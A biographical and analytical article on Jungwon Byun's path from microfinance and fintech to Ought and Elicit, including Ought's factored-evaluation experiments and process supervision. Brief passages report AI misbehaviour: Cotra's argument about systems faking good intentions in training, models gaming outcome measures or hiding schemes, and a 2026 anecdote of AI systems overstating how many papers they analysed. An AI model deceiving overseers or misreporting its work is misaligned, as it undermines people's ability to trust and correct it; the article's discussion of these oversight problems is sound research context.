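# Jungwon Byun: from microfinance and fintech to Ought and Elicit

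## Education and work in finance before AI

Jungwon Byun is cofounder and chief operating officer of Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant for scientists. She was previously chief operating officer of Ought, a nonprofit research lab started by the cognitive scientist Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought built Elicit and spun it off in September 2023. The lab worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when people cannot easily check the work. Byun's career matters to that field because she helped run the lab and then helped turn its methods into a commercial product.

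Byun graduated cum laude from Yale with a bachelor's degree in economics, according to Elicit's *Our team*. She ran the Elmseed Enterprise Fund, a student lender in New Haven, then worked on digital payments in Zambia, worked briefly at the management consultancy Oliver Wyman, and led growth at Upstart, an online lending company in California. *Jungwon Byun*, her page on the profile aggregator The Org, also lists studies in Chinese at the Beijing Institute of Education and in economics and history at two Argentine universities.

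The Org, an aggregator, is the only source with exact years for most of Byun's early jobs: Elmseed from 2012 to 2013, Zambia in 2014, Oliver Wyman in 2015 and Upstart from 2015 to 2019. Byun has roughly confirmed the Upstart years. In an interview for KQED's *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (2026), she recalled moving from New York to the San Francisco Bay Area for that job in 2015, and in a 2024 Latent Space podcast, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, she dated her decision to build something of her own to 2019. She has not confirmed the earlier years, but they fit what else is known about the organisations.

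### Elmseed

Four Yale undergraduates founded Elmseed in 2001 to make small business loans to people in New Haven whom banks would probably turn away. They copied the method from Grameen Bank, which Muhammad Yunus had started in Bangladesh in 1976. Microlending is hard to sustain in a rich country. *Cash for Change*, a feature in the Yale student magazine The New Journal, explained that many tiny loans take a lot of labour, American wages are high, and regulation limits the interest that might cover the cost. The founders therefore staffed the fund with unpaid students.

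A new client could borrow $1,500 and, after repaying that loan, $3,000, then $6,000, then $12,000, Josh Sweren, a former chief strategy officer of the fund, told the Yale Daily News in 2008. Elmseed ran no credit checks and asked for no collateral, relying instead on the other borrowers. Clients joined groups of three to five and presented their loan proposals to fellow clients at meetings every two weeks. If the group approved a loan, Elmseed would approve it too. Nobody could take out a new loan while another member of the group was behind on payments, so members had reason to question weak business plans and chase late payers. The New Journal described one early client, a hot-dog vendor who tried to sell winter clothes on New Haven Green. Cheaper sellers drove him out within a few months, and after money troubles and personal crises he defaulted. The rest of his group raised the money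 and paid off his loan.

Sweren put the repayment rate at around 90 percent, but the fund was in some trouble by then. Edgcomb and Gomez (2009), in *Can Student-run Microfinance Organizations Help Address Issues of Scale and Sustainability*, studied Elmseed for a charitable foundation after the Associated Press had reported that the fund paid its own way, and found that it did not. Thirty students were serving eight clients. Elmseed had lent almost $60,000 in eight years, had made no new loans for a year and a half, and estimated that about half of the $7,600 still outstanding was late or at risk. Every summer the staff shrank from 30 to three, and the students running the fund blamed some of the late payments on six months in which they had lost contact with borrowers. They were also giving up on group lending. Alice Song, one of the two directors, told the researchers that American borrowers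 did not seem to have the social ties that make peer pressure work in Bangladesh.

Byun's term came three or four years later. Edgcomb and Gomez (2012), in *Catching Fire*, described Elmseed as the oldest of the American student-founded lenders and still entirely student-run, with better procedures than any of its peers for handing over to new groups of undergraduates. Lending had become a small part of its work. In the year before March 2014, the fund advised 38 clients and lent $13,655 to five of them, an average of about $2,700 each, according to *Pioneering College Microfinance Program Gains State-of-The-Art Technology* (2014), a press release from the banking-software company Mambu. That period probably overlaps the end of Byun's time in charge. The release quotes a different chief executive, Jadon Montero, which is consistent with The Org's dates.

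NextBillion's *Jungwon Byun*, a contributor page on a website about business and development, gives her title as CEO and co-Executive Director of Elmseed Enterprise Fund. According to *Organizational Structure*, a page on the fund's own wiki, Elmseed had two Executive Directors, the CEO and the chief operating officer, who oversaw all operations, set the direction for growth, dealt with the board and outside organisations, started new projects and settled conflicts. They also had to keep five departments on schedule: client services, client recruitment, fundraising, finance and strategy. The wiki page is undated, but it follows one board member's career past 2011, so it describes the fund at about the time Byun led it.

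At least in 2009, the board made the final decisions on loans, not the two directors. Edgcomb and Gomez reported that the directors and their executive team each worked 10 to 25 hours a week, which is a lot for a student activity. One director complained that this covered only the basics and left too little time for strategy. "CEO" was therefore a shared, unpaid, part-time post leading a few dozen volunteers. It was still real management, because borrowers' money was at stake and the staff turned over constantly.

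### Zambia and the Zoona article

Byun next worked on digital financial services at Financial Sector Deepening Zambia, an organisation that tries to widen access to banking and payments in the country. While there she studied Zoona, a Zambian start-up that let people send cash to one another through local agents. After joining Oliver Wyman, she used what she had learned to write *The Big Advantages of Being Small*, which tries to explain how a company with little capital competed successfully against multinational telecom operators such as MTN and Airtel.

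She begins by arguing that customers will use a money-transfer service only if there are enough agents nearby to take in and pay out cash, while agents will stay in business only if enough customers come to them. The telecom companies tried to solve this by signing up the shops and kiosks that already sold their airtime, then registering customers in bulk through promotions. Many of those customers never used the service, so agents earned too little and stopped offering it. The service became unreliable, and more customers gave up. The companies typically responded with further discounts and advertising aimed only at customers.

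Zoona's managers called the agents the company's primary customers and mapped every stage of an agent's relationship with it, from first hearing of Zoona to opening several branches. Qualifying agents got their booth, signs and supplies through loans from the lending charity Kiva. Byun contrasted this with the mobile operators, which, according to Zoona's co-founder Brett Magrath, built up sales through their agents and then cut the agents' margins.

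Zoona could not afford to visit every agent who had gone quiet, so analysts in Cape Town estimated how much business each agent should be doing and compared it with the actual figure to show managers where to step in. They were also building a decision tree to recommend a response, such as a phone call, a visit, or an invitation to Cape Town for an agent who had done well. Zoona let agents' electronic balances fall below zero during the day so that they did not have to turn customers away, provided they settled up the next morning. It was also developing scorecards from agents' records that could serve as credit scores.

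The company treated agents as customers, but in practice this applied only to the promising ones. Keith Davies, who ran finance and data analytics, told Byun that the company preferred to spend its effort on strong agents and would tolerate some inactive ones.

Byun reported that by November 2014, 200,000 people had sent money through Zoona in a 30-day period, and the company was handling more than 500,000 transactions worth $25 million a month, or about $50 each. The 200,000 figure counts only senders. She noted that many competitors also count recipients, which she said would double Zoona's total to 400,000.

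The comparison with competitors is the weak part of the article. Byun wrote in the title that Zoona was beating the major players, but she gave no transaction figures for any of them, and everyone she quoted on the company's strategy worked for Zoona. She also reported that in early 2014 Zoona played down its bulk payments, business payments and electronic vouchers to concentrate on money transfer, which had always brought in about 94 percent of its revenue. This narrower focus, rather than the reasons she gave, may explain some of the growth. Her account of why the telecom companies' agents kept dropping out is more persuasive, because she explains the failure step by step and does not rely on Zoona's numbers.

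### Upstart

Byun worked only briefly at Oliver Wyman, which The Org lists under 2015 alone. That year she left New York to join Upstart, a move she told KQED she made reluctantly. She had already begun to think about an AI tool of her own. Upstart, founded in 2012, was raising money to expand. FT Partners, an investment bank that advised the company, recorded a $35 million funding round in July 2015.

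Upstart's business was deciding who should get a loan, a question Byun had already encountered at Elmseed and Zoona. Elmseed had asked an applicant's fellow borrowers. Upstart used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. Most lenders rely heavily on credit scores, which puts people with short credit histories at a disadvantage. Upstart's model used education and employment history as well as credit score and income, according to the company's application to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator (Upstart, 2020). Banks and other investors funded the loans. Chief executive Dave Girouard said in an interview, *Upstart CEO talks major IPO ‘pop,’ A.I. racial bias, and Google* (Hackett, 2020), that the typical customer wanted a cheaper loan to replace credit-card debt at 20 to 25 percent interest.

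Using education to judge borrowers raised concerns about discrimination. In September 2017, while Byun was there, the regulator wrote to Upstart that its staff had no present intention of recommending action against the model under fair-lending law. In 2020, after she had left, a group of US senators still challenged the company over possible racial effects. Girouard conceded to Hackett that such concerns were reasonable and called for constant testing.

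Byun was Head of Growth, a title start-ups give to the person responsible for gaining and keeping customers. No source shows that she built the model. *Nate Yu*, the venture firm Mucker's profile of someone who held the same title at a delivery company, lists customer acquisition, user retention and experiments judged by measured results, in roles across marketing and product. At an online lender, that would mean attracting applicants, getting more of them to finish applying, and holding down the cost of each resulting loan.

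Elicit, her own company, states that Byun helped Upstart "scale 5x in revenue and originations", originations being the total value of new loans, but gives no start or end date for the increase. The best independent figures come from late in her time there. After talking to Girouard, Renton (2018) reported in *Upstart Riding Automation and Bank Partnerships to Profitability* that Upstart had issued about 230,000 loans worth $2.8 billion and was adding roughly $180 million a month. Loan volume was on course to double from 2017 to 2018.

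If lending doubled in 2018 alone, it had to grow only two and a half times over the rest of Byun's four years to increase fivefold overall. Upstart had made its first loan only around the middle of 2014, so its lending was still very small when she arrived. The claim about originations is therefore plausible, and it may even understate the growth if Elicit is counting from 2015. Renton gave no figure for 2015, so the exact multiple is unconfirmed. The claim about revenue is harder to judge because Renton reported profits of $1 million to $2 million a month but gave no revenue figure.

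Elicit says Byun "helped" Upstart grow, which seems about right. Girouard told Renton that investors wanted more loans than Upstart could offer and would have funded twice the volume. The company therefore needed more borrowers whom its model would approve, and finding applicants is growth work. Renton also noted that the cost of acquiring customers per loan had stayed stable even as lending accelerated. That is a good result for a growth team, since companies often have to pay more for each additional customer. But the underwriting engineers also played a large part. By then Upstart was processing two-thirds of its loans automatically, in a median time of 28 minutes compared with 50 hours for those handled by staff, and a faster process loses fewer applicants.

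Byun's career before Ought was closer to marketing than to "tech operations", a common shorthand for it. Upstart was the only technology company that employed her in these years, and her job there was growth. She told Latent Space that "my background was in marketing", although a head of growth usually works on the product as well. Her clearest operations job was at Elmseed, where an undergraduate staff provided small loans and business advice. The "tech operations" label may come from her next title, chief operating officer of Ought.

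## How Byun came to AI and joined Ought

Byun told Latent Space that she had long wanted to found a company, but only on an idea that still interested her after several years. Around 2015, after friends struggled with their mental health and she found almost no support for them, she began to wonder whether AI could help people work through overwhelming thoughts. She had talked things through with one friend in person and thought software might do something similar for people who had nobody to turn to.

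She did not act on the idea then. She didn't feel ready to start a company and thought the technology wasn't ready either, so she went to Upstart and learned how a technology company works.

By 2019 Byun felt ready to build something of her own rather than climb a career ladder. Most of what she saw in the industry didn't inspire her, but AI and cryptocurrency both seemed exciting. She chose AI because the people in it seemed a little nicer and perhaps slightly more trustworthy. That was almost certainly not her only reason, since the idea she had had for four years already depended on AI.

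### Ought before she joined

Andreas Stuhlmüller had been interested in AI since childhood. After school he started a company, hoping to get rich and use the money to influence how AI developed. He did not get rich, and he went back to university, took a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. He told Latent Space that his goal was to make tools for clearer reasoning and sounder decisions. Academia was a poor place to do this because academics struggle to hire great engineers and all work is scheduled around the next paper. He tried a start-up for a while, decided it was too early, and set up a nonprofit lab to do research until it became clearer how to get machines to reason.

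Sources disagree about when Ought was founded. Cause IQ's *Ought*, a nonprofit database entry, gives 2016. The best evidence is Ought's first tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Ought Inc*, which covers 12 September 2017 to the end of February 2018. Ought ticked the box for an initial return, reported no assets at the start of the period, and dated its first donation to 12 September. Stuhlmüller may have registered the organisation earlier, which would explain the 2016 date, but Ought began operating as a lab in September 2017. He worked there full time and took no salary in those first months.

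Ought's board consisted of Stuhlmüller, Paul Christiano and Owain Evans. Christiano was an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and Evans worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford. Christiano was also one of Ought's donors and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave the lab $525,000 in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, *Ought* (2018), lists his enthusiasm for the plan and the foundation's trust in his judgement among the reasons for the grant. Ought's early backing therefore depended heavily on Christiano's opinion, although the foundation also cited Stuhlmüller's prototypes and his willingness to change course.

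The lab's main project was factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into small parts that people or machines can answer separately, then combining the answers. In a mid-2018 update, Ought reported that it had built two prototype apps but had done no serious experiments with them. Stuhlmüller had also worked about 400 hours on a separate project to predict the judgements people reach after long thought, with what the lab called relatively little scientific gain. The lab also had a backlog of office work, such as buying insurance and writing down procedures.

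Ought was already looking for a chief operating officer. It had hired Ben Rachbach, a former software engineer and charity analyst, as interim head of operations so that it could take its time filling the permanent post. By the end of the year it had considered about 60 candidates and brought four in for interviews. Ought (2018) explained in its December update that its standards were very high because it wanted one person to help lead the organisation, understand the research at a high level, contribute substantially to recruiting, and keep daily operations running. It was starting to consider a narrower role instead, such as director of operations. It also admitted that it had not made clear how much it was a research lab and how much it aimed to build a product.

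A team page from around that time lists only three staff: Stuhlmüller, Rachbach and a research engineer, Derek Elkins. Money was also fairly tight. Ought spent $546,000 in the year to the end of February 2019 and finished it with net assets of about $293,000, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*.

### How Byun and Stuhlmüller assessed each other

A close friend introduced Byun to Stuhlmüller. She then read the blog posts and papers on Ought's website and thought they sounded like her own writing. Friends she asked for advice said the same. She was looking for someone who shared her values and had skills that complemented hers. Stuhlmüller was a researcher who had spent years in universities and had little of her commercial experience.

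Byun and Stuhlmüller then questioned each other in a shared document that grew to about 50 pages. Start-up founders often use ready-made lists of questions, but they wrote their own, asking what each of them valued and how they would approach various decisions. Byun also gave Stuhlmüller all her past performance reviews. He had none to share, but she could judge him by his published work.

Both sides examined each other more closely than is usual in hiring, which suggests that they were choosing a partner as well as filling a vacancy. This suited the post Ought had advertised, since anyone who helped lead the lab would need to agree with Stuhlmüller about its purpose.

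Byun saw a link between Ought's research and a product she had imagined in 2015, which would break complex, overwhelming thoughts into small pieces. Ought was breaking up hard questions in much the same way. But her tool would have helped one distressed person think, whereas Ought wanted to know whether many people, each seeing a fragment of a problem, could solve it or check someone else's solution. Ought also had personal decisions in mind, and its *What we do and why* (2019) includes "What career should I pursue?" alongside climate policy among the questions the lab hoped AI would help answer.

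### Her argument for working on alignment

Byun explained her motives to Latent Space in 2024, five years after she joined, so her account may partly reflect what she learned in the job. She described AI as "the most powerful optimizer of our time". An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever best achieves a given goal. She said society had not worked out where to direct that power, and that directing a tremendous amount of it at the wrong thing would be disastrous. She therefore thought people should use AI for something like good reasoning, which would help them decide what they ought to do, and not just for generating advertisements. She also thought that if AI systems became superintelligent, people would need ways to evaluate whether the systems were doing the right thing.

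Byun assumed that AI would be this powerful, saying it was clear. She also did not explain why a badly chosen goal would lead to disaster and not just waste, and her own example, advertising, is closer to waste.

Ought gave part of the missing argument in a post announcing $3.8 million in donations. It argued that developers face many pressures to build systems that optimize for quick, plentiful signals such as retweets and video views, which reward content for looking appealing, whether or not it is good. If so, AI will tend to pursue poor goals unless somebody works to prevent it. That makes Byun's worry more plausible, but it doesn't show that the result would be disastrous.

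In a public question session in August 2022, someone asked Ought why its work would not "kill us all". Ought replied that it feared AI systems capable of sophisticated planning that people did not know how to direct. It referred the questioner to an essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for the reasons to expect such systems. As Ought summarised her argument, the danger arises when developers train a whole system on a feedback signal, usually human ratings of its output. A system that fakes the right intentions during training can get the same ratings as one that has them, and could then cause a catastrophe once it is in use.

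Byun worried that people would give AI the wrong goal. Cotra argues that they may choose a good goal and still end up with a system that pursues something else. Only Cotra's case is an alignment problem in the usual sense, and better reasoning about goals would not solve it. Byun's call for ways to evaluate AI is the part of her argument that addresses it.

She also gave that part the most support. She pointed out that a person would have to judge the work of an AI system that might have read far more than any person could. Ought imitated this situation by asking people who had seen only a little of a text to evaluate the work of people who had read all of it. The example shows why ordinary checking would fail, but not that a better method exists. Ought acknowledged in October 2019 that it had not yet made its own method work reliably.

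Byun's case for building reasoning tools also depends on the assumption that people who can reason better will choose better goals. The questioner in 2022 challenged this by pointing out that open-ended reasoning could also help someone with persuasion or military robotics. Ought answered that a tool is usually less useful for purposes its makers did not intend, and that Ought could monitor and restrict how people used its product. Monitoring might stop some misuse, but the first argument is weak because reasoning is useful for almost anything. For example, planning a weapons programme takes many of the same skills as planning a vaccination campaign.

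None of this depended on powerful AI arriving soon, and in 2019 Byun did not expect it to. She used to tell Stuhlmüller that he was wasting his time on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that she regarded as a toy. She later conceded that he had been right. Her view changed one evening at Ought's office in North Beach, San Francisco, when she and Stuhlmüller tried T-NLG, a Microsoft model that could hold a conversation for a few turns longer. She told KQED that she first realised then that transformative AI would come in her lifetime. Until that point, even the enthusiasts she knew had talked about 2050 and preparing for the next generation.

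The careers charity 80,000 Hours emphasises risk more in its profile *Jungwon Byun*. It says she became interested in the potential and dangers of artificial general intelligence, and realised that she might do the most good by using AI to improve knowledge and decision-making. The charity claims only a limited influence on her. She found its website and podcast in 2019, and they helped her learn quickly about AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

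It is unclear from the profile whether this happened before or after she joined Ought in June, so the charity's material may have helped her decide or only prepared her for the job. Ought had already found some of its candidates for chief operating officer through 80,000 Hours, and Christiano had discussed the lab on the charity's podcast in 2018. But Byun credits her friend with the introduction.

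### Whether she co-founded Ought

According to Ought's October 2019 update, Byun joined as COO that June and ran finance, legal matters, recruiting and the operational side of experiments. The update does not call her a founder, and a year earlier Open Philanthropy had named only Stuhlmüller as founder.

Byun's title soon changed. A later team page, probably from 2020, lists her as "Cofounder & COO" and Stuhlmüller, previously "President & board member", as "Cofounder & President". Ought's tax return for the year ending February 2020 also lists her as cofounder, but she may have gained the title later, because organisations file these returns after the year ends and Ought had taken more than ten months to file its first. The returns for the years ending in February 2023 and 2024 list her only as chief operating officer, as does her profile on a forum used by alignment researchers, where she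 posts as jungofthewon.

Stuhlmüller agreed with a Latent Space host that he had started first and Byun had joined later. He added that what he had started was very different from what Ought and Elicit became, so it was fair to say that she had co-founded it. He also writes in Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller* that he himself "cofounded" Ought.

Byun did not co-found Ought in the sense of bringing it into existence. The lab had been running for 21 months when she arrived, and it already had a board, donors, staff and a research programme. The 80,000 Hours statement that she co-founded it in 2019 is wrong in this sense, and her own wording to KQED, "we had started this research lab", is loose.

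People also use the word for someone who joins early and helps lead and reshape an organisation. There is much better evidence that it fits Byun in this sense. She was one of the first few employees, and from the year ending February 2021 to the year ending February 2024 her annual salary was always within $4,000 of Stuhlmüller's, according to ProPublica. She had less formal power, since he sat on the board for most of that time and she never did. She also could not have received founder's shares, because a nonprofit has no shareholders.

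Stuhlmüller's explanation fits some of the changes at Ought better than others. The lab made its biggest change of research method in March 2019, three months before Byun arrived, when it switched from asking participants to break up tasks to asking them to break up the evaluation of answers. The lab decided to build a product at the start of 2021, when she had been helping to run it for a year and a half. That product was Elicit, and she was there from its beginning, so her current title of cofounder is accurate in the ordinary sense.

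## Running Ought and turning research into a product, 2019 to 2023

When Byun arrived in June 2019, Ought was running a question-and-answer game with human players. By October, more than 60 people were taking part for a combined total of over 150 hours a week, and Byun was in charge of keeping the experiments running.

### The 650-character experiment

The game tested factored evaluation, which applies factored cognition to judging an expert's answer instead of producing one. Ought had switched to this method that March, partly because breaking up any interesting task produced a huge number of pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku, and if experts can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild their work from scratch. Ought also wanted to score answers by quality because it hoped to train AI systems on the scores.

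Each game began with a question about a text, such as what a critic for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts read the whole review and each gave an answer. One answered honestly, while the other tried to make a wrong answer seem plausible. A judge who could read at most 650 characters, or roughly 100 words, had to pick the honest answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and the experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations.

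The judge could not check the replies against the review either. Ought therefore gave each follow-up question to a new judge with the same reading limit. That judge also had to choose between an honest and a malicious answer and could ask further questions. For example, if the first judge asked whether the critic liked the singing, a second might ask for the harshest sentence about the singer, and a third would then only have to compare two quotations. The process ended when judges could choose without asking more questions.

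The judges stood in for people and the experts for AI systems. Byun told Latent Space that Ought had in effect given its participants context windows, the limits on how much text a language model can take in at once. If judges with such limits could reliably spot the honest expert, people might be able to supervise AI on questions they could not answer themselves.

Ought did not get that far. One game went on for more than two months without a result, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments from 42 questions. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts explored only one line of questioning and conceded the rest. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many players found tricks that worked only for these rules and for album reviews. Even skilled players made careless mistakes, which could let the malicious expert win. By October, Ought had decided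 to devise strategies itself and test them one layer at a time.

### Judging arguments step by step

Ought (2020) named Byun among the five people who did the research for its next, simpler experiment, so her work already went beyond operations. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The whole argument failed if the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low.

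Ought analysed 2,722 judgements of arguments about 49 reviews. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two-layer arguments, the method classified 69 percent of the claims correctly and accepted only one of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the data, and the same kind of fitting gave 55 percent accuracy even when judges had no evidence. With two other cut-offs, accuracy on the two-layer arguments fell to 59 and 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method brittle.

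The theory also predicts that judges will do better when experts break an argument into more layers. Judges were 69 percent accurate with two layers and 65 percent accurate with one, but Ought said its results did not show whether the difference was significant.

Some of the mistakes suggest a deeper difficulty with factored evaluation, which works only if someone can fit the decisive evidence into a piece small enough for a judge to read. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" but meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. The clues to this were scattered through the review and did not fit into a short quotation. Ought suggested using larger arguments and letting the opposing expert explain the problem, but it had not tried either.

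Evans (2020) shared the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers. The only comment came later from Wei Dai, a regular contributor, who found the experiments inconclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups, but nobody replied. Ought had ended the factored evaluation experiments in late 2019, as it mentioned in a post about forecasting.

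Stuhlmüller gave a partial explanation in Ought's August 2022 AMA. He said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as designing the method, and that when an experiment failed, the lab could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was unnecessarily difficult. The experiments therefore did not refute factored cognition, but they gave little reason to think it would work on much harder questions.

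### GPT-2 and T-NLG

Ought used people in these experiments because the language models of 2019 could not do the work. A small team led by William Saunders tried to automate part of it with GPT-2. They trained the model to split questions into parts. The questions came from Complex Web Questions, a dataset of trivia that takes several steps to answer, such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system searched Google for each part, combined the results, and answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly.

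The team also tried estimation problems, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, where the right first step is to divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched a person's only 15 percent of the time. Ought considered the two results weak evidence that the approach was promising.

Byun's early dismissal of GPT-2 was therefore understandable. She told KQED that it was "barely coherent". T-NLG, the model that changed her mind, had 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Microsoft announced it in *Turing-NLG* (February 2020), so her evening with it was no earlier than that. Afterwards, she thought "you people have no idea" as she passed people enjoying dinner in North Beach on her way to the train.

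Her evidence so far was a few turns of conversation, but GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, soon gave her stronger evidence. A chapter on Elicit published by the OECD illustrates the improvement with a test in which a model must recognize that each sentence pairs a definition with a word, then supply the next word. GPT-2 produced nonsense, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, correctly answered "Catalyst". Byun told Latent Space that GPT-3 showed it was time to build tools with AI.

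### From forecasting to literature reviews

Ought moved toward building a product gradually, though Byun dates the decision to the start of 2021. In 2020 it already had a forecasting tool called Elicit, which helped people turn vague beliefs into probabilities on questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. The team had first considered a tool for literature reviews but dropped the idea because it expected many others to build one. After a few months of work on forecasting, it concluded that people struggled more with the research behind the probabilities than with the probabilities themselves.

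On 16 December 2020, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) invited LessWrong users to try new features for this research. A user gave GPT-3 a few examples of a task, and Elicit repeated it across up to thousands of publications or datasets. Existing tasks included finding think-tank reports and splitting a vague question into more specific ones. The decision a few weeks later probably committed the lab to making this kind of tool its main work.

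Byun said that publishing research helps people only if someone else puts it into a product, whereas building the product helps them more directly. She said that she and Stuhlmüller were both "product people at heart" and wanted to make a concrete difference to people's lives.

This is a good reason to build a tool for scientists, who benefit as soon as they use it, but a weaker reason to build one for alignment, since AI companies will not train their models differently just because scientists like Elicit. A LessWrong user similarly objected that Ought's plan required it either to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or to influence whoever did. jungofthewon replied that this was true of all alignment research, and that even safety researchers at DeepMind had to convince the rest of the company. She was right, but this meant that Ought still relied on others to apply its ideas, even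 with a product. Stuhlmüller answered in the question session that Elicit could prove that a safer approach also worked better, so that companies would copy it out of self-interest.

The team spent several months working alongside researchers to find out what they needed. Elicit's website said almost nothing about the product, but people kept signing up, and the team used a form to ask them why. They overwhelmingly wanted help with literature reviews. Byun was reluctant because it sounded hard and she feared getting lost in academic work. Stuhlmüller thought it was the right problem, so she agreed to try it, with the aim of launching a feature every week and doubling the number of users every month, so that they would at least find out quickly if it failed.

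Stuhlmüller built the first version in a weekend. A user typed a question and got back a list of claims loosely based on papers, many of them irrelevant. The team printed bad results and hung them on the wall to shame itself into improving them. Later versions summarised papers and extracted data from them, following the method of a systematic review. In such a review, about five people may spend more than a year searching thousands of papers and recording details from the relevant ones.

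In 2021, Ought reported that about 1,500 people used Elicit each month. In August 2022, Byun said that monthly users had reached about 10,000 and that more than 45,000 people had tried it. She also said that users reported saving one or two hours a week, and that Ought would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point.

### Process supervision and ICE

Ought built Elicit around process supervision, which means checking or training an AI system on the steps it takes, not only on its final answer. Ought (2022) gave the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on which product launches and hires later made money. Under process supervision, they would instead train it to recommend decisions that a person, helped by AI tools, judged sound in advance.

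Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives two main arguments for supervising process. For long-range forecasts and many policy decisions, the outcome comes too late to train on. And a powerful system trained only on outcomes may learn to game the measure of success. Ought also worried that developers who had built their systems around outcomes would find it hard to switch.

A team member showed how this could work in Elicit. To find out whether a study was double-blind, the system could check whether participants knew which treatment they were getting, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentioned one. A person can easily verify the last answer. Byun told Latent Space that this also makes it easier to find which step went wrong.

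*Thoughts on process-based supervision* credits Ought's post on the subject to Byun and Stuhlmüller. Byun has said that Ought "really pioneered this idea", which is partly true. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, cited their post in an essay on alignment but said he had got the idea mainly from Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board. Ought's clearer contribution was arguing publicly for process-based supervision and trying it in a working product.

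The best early evidence for process supervision came from OpenAI. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained to assess each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics. Elicit's users work in fields such as medicine, where it is often harder to tell whether a step is correct.

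Stuhlmüller returned to the question in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast interview with both founders. He had recently asked several AI systems to analyse about 100 papers, then asked how many they had actually analysed. Some replied that they had not done what he asked. He blamed training that rewards convincing results, but thought it was an open question whether to check the steps or find better ways to check the results.

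Ought also built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a viewer for the steps that let developers chain together calls to a language model and inspect what happened at each one. Byun recalled that the lab made it in about 2021 and that it was probably the first tool of its kind. According to a description Stuhlmüller posted, he and Byun presented ICE at an online meeting in September 2022, along with work on judging the evidence from randomised trials. Ought's *Updates* lists ICE alongside a tutorial on factored cognition with language models.

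In the 2026 interview Byun said she had learned from ICE that replaying every step is an inefficient way to check an AI system and does not really scale. She now favours separate tests, such as changing an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes, or looking for contradictions. This significantly qualifies Ought's original case, because even if each step is simple enough for a person to understand, there may be far too many to read. Ought had already found this when its game went on for two months.

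### Objections on the forums

Byun's forum posts were mostly about using Elicit and improving research, and she rarely made a full case for Ought's safety claims. By April 2021, she had suggested checking GPT-3 for consistency by asking why it called Harvard a "center for innovation", then whether the same reason applied to Microsoft. She also proposed testing whether GPT-3 could match two experts, who had read the papers in full, at choosing which ones to include in a review. This would have been a practical follow-up to the 650-character experiment. When others debated whether people could break up real problems at all, she thought they could keep trading examples indefinitely. She wanted alignment researchers to find better ways to learn from results, perhaps by registering their predictions before an experiment.

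Longterm Wiki's *Ought's Theory of Change* credits the lab's main statement of its strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can, to both Byun and Stuhlmüller. But *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies* shows that he wrote the replies to objections to that statement and the answers on alignment and misuse in the August 2022 question session. Byun answered the session's questions about users, funding and the lab's relationship with effective altruism. She said some of her colleagues strongly identified with the movement, while others had only recently heard of it.

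Yonatan Cale, one of the questioners, doubted that breaking up a task would make AI safe, because the models doing the small parts could themselves have the wrong goals. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought aimed to use smaller models, which would be less able to hide a scheme, and to give them well-defined tasks that people could test thoroughly. This would reduce the risk if the models were small, but it is little reassurance about large models doing small jobs, and Ought had built its research assistant on GPT-3, one of the largest language models of its time.

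A commenter on the strategy post also asked whether Elicit would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Stuhlmüller argued that if Elicit was useful enough to accelerate AI research, it would be just as useful for safety research. He expected Elicit to reduce overall risk by improving people's thinking and encouraging safer ways to build AI. He added that Ought would focus on helping safety researchers, but admitted it was not yet doing this very well.

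His argument does not settle the matter, because far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe. A tool that helps both groups equally could still bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to control them. The commenter remained uneasy for another reason, saying that important decision-makers rarely care enough about major risks, even familiar ones such as pandemics. In the August session, Lorenzo Buonanno asked whether Elicit would accelerate AGI research and whether it might be better to slow such research down, but nobody answered in the thread.

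### What the chief operating officer did

Byun had little administrative staff at first. Contractors helped with payroll, visas, recruiting and the network of experiment participants, and a team page from about 2020 lists a business operations analyst. Byun also did some very basic work. After one recruitment notice drew more applicants than Ought could handle, Byun, posting as jungofthewon, announced that the lab was taking it down and apologised for the delay in replying.

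Her job changed once Ought had a product. She recruited testers, advertised engineering and other jobs, helped decide what to build and answered users' questions. By August 2022 the lab had ten people, about half in the Bay Area and the rest in New York, Texas, Spain and Britain. One was Charlie, a machine learning intern who had just finished his first year at the University of Warwick when he applied. He did better on Ought's hiring test than anyone before him, and Byun and her colleagues persuaded him to take a year off from his degree.

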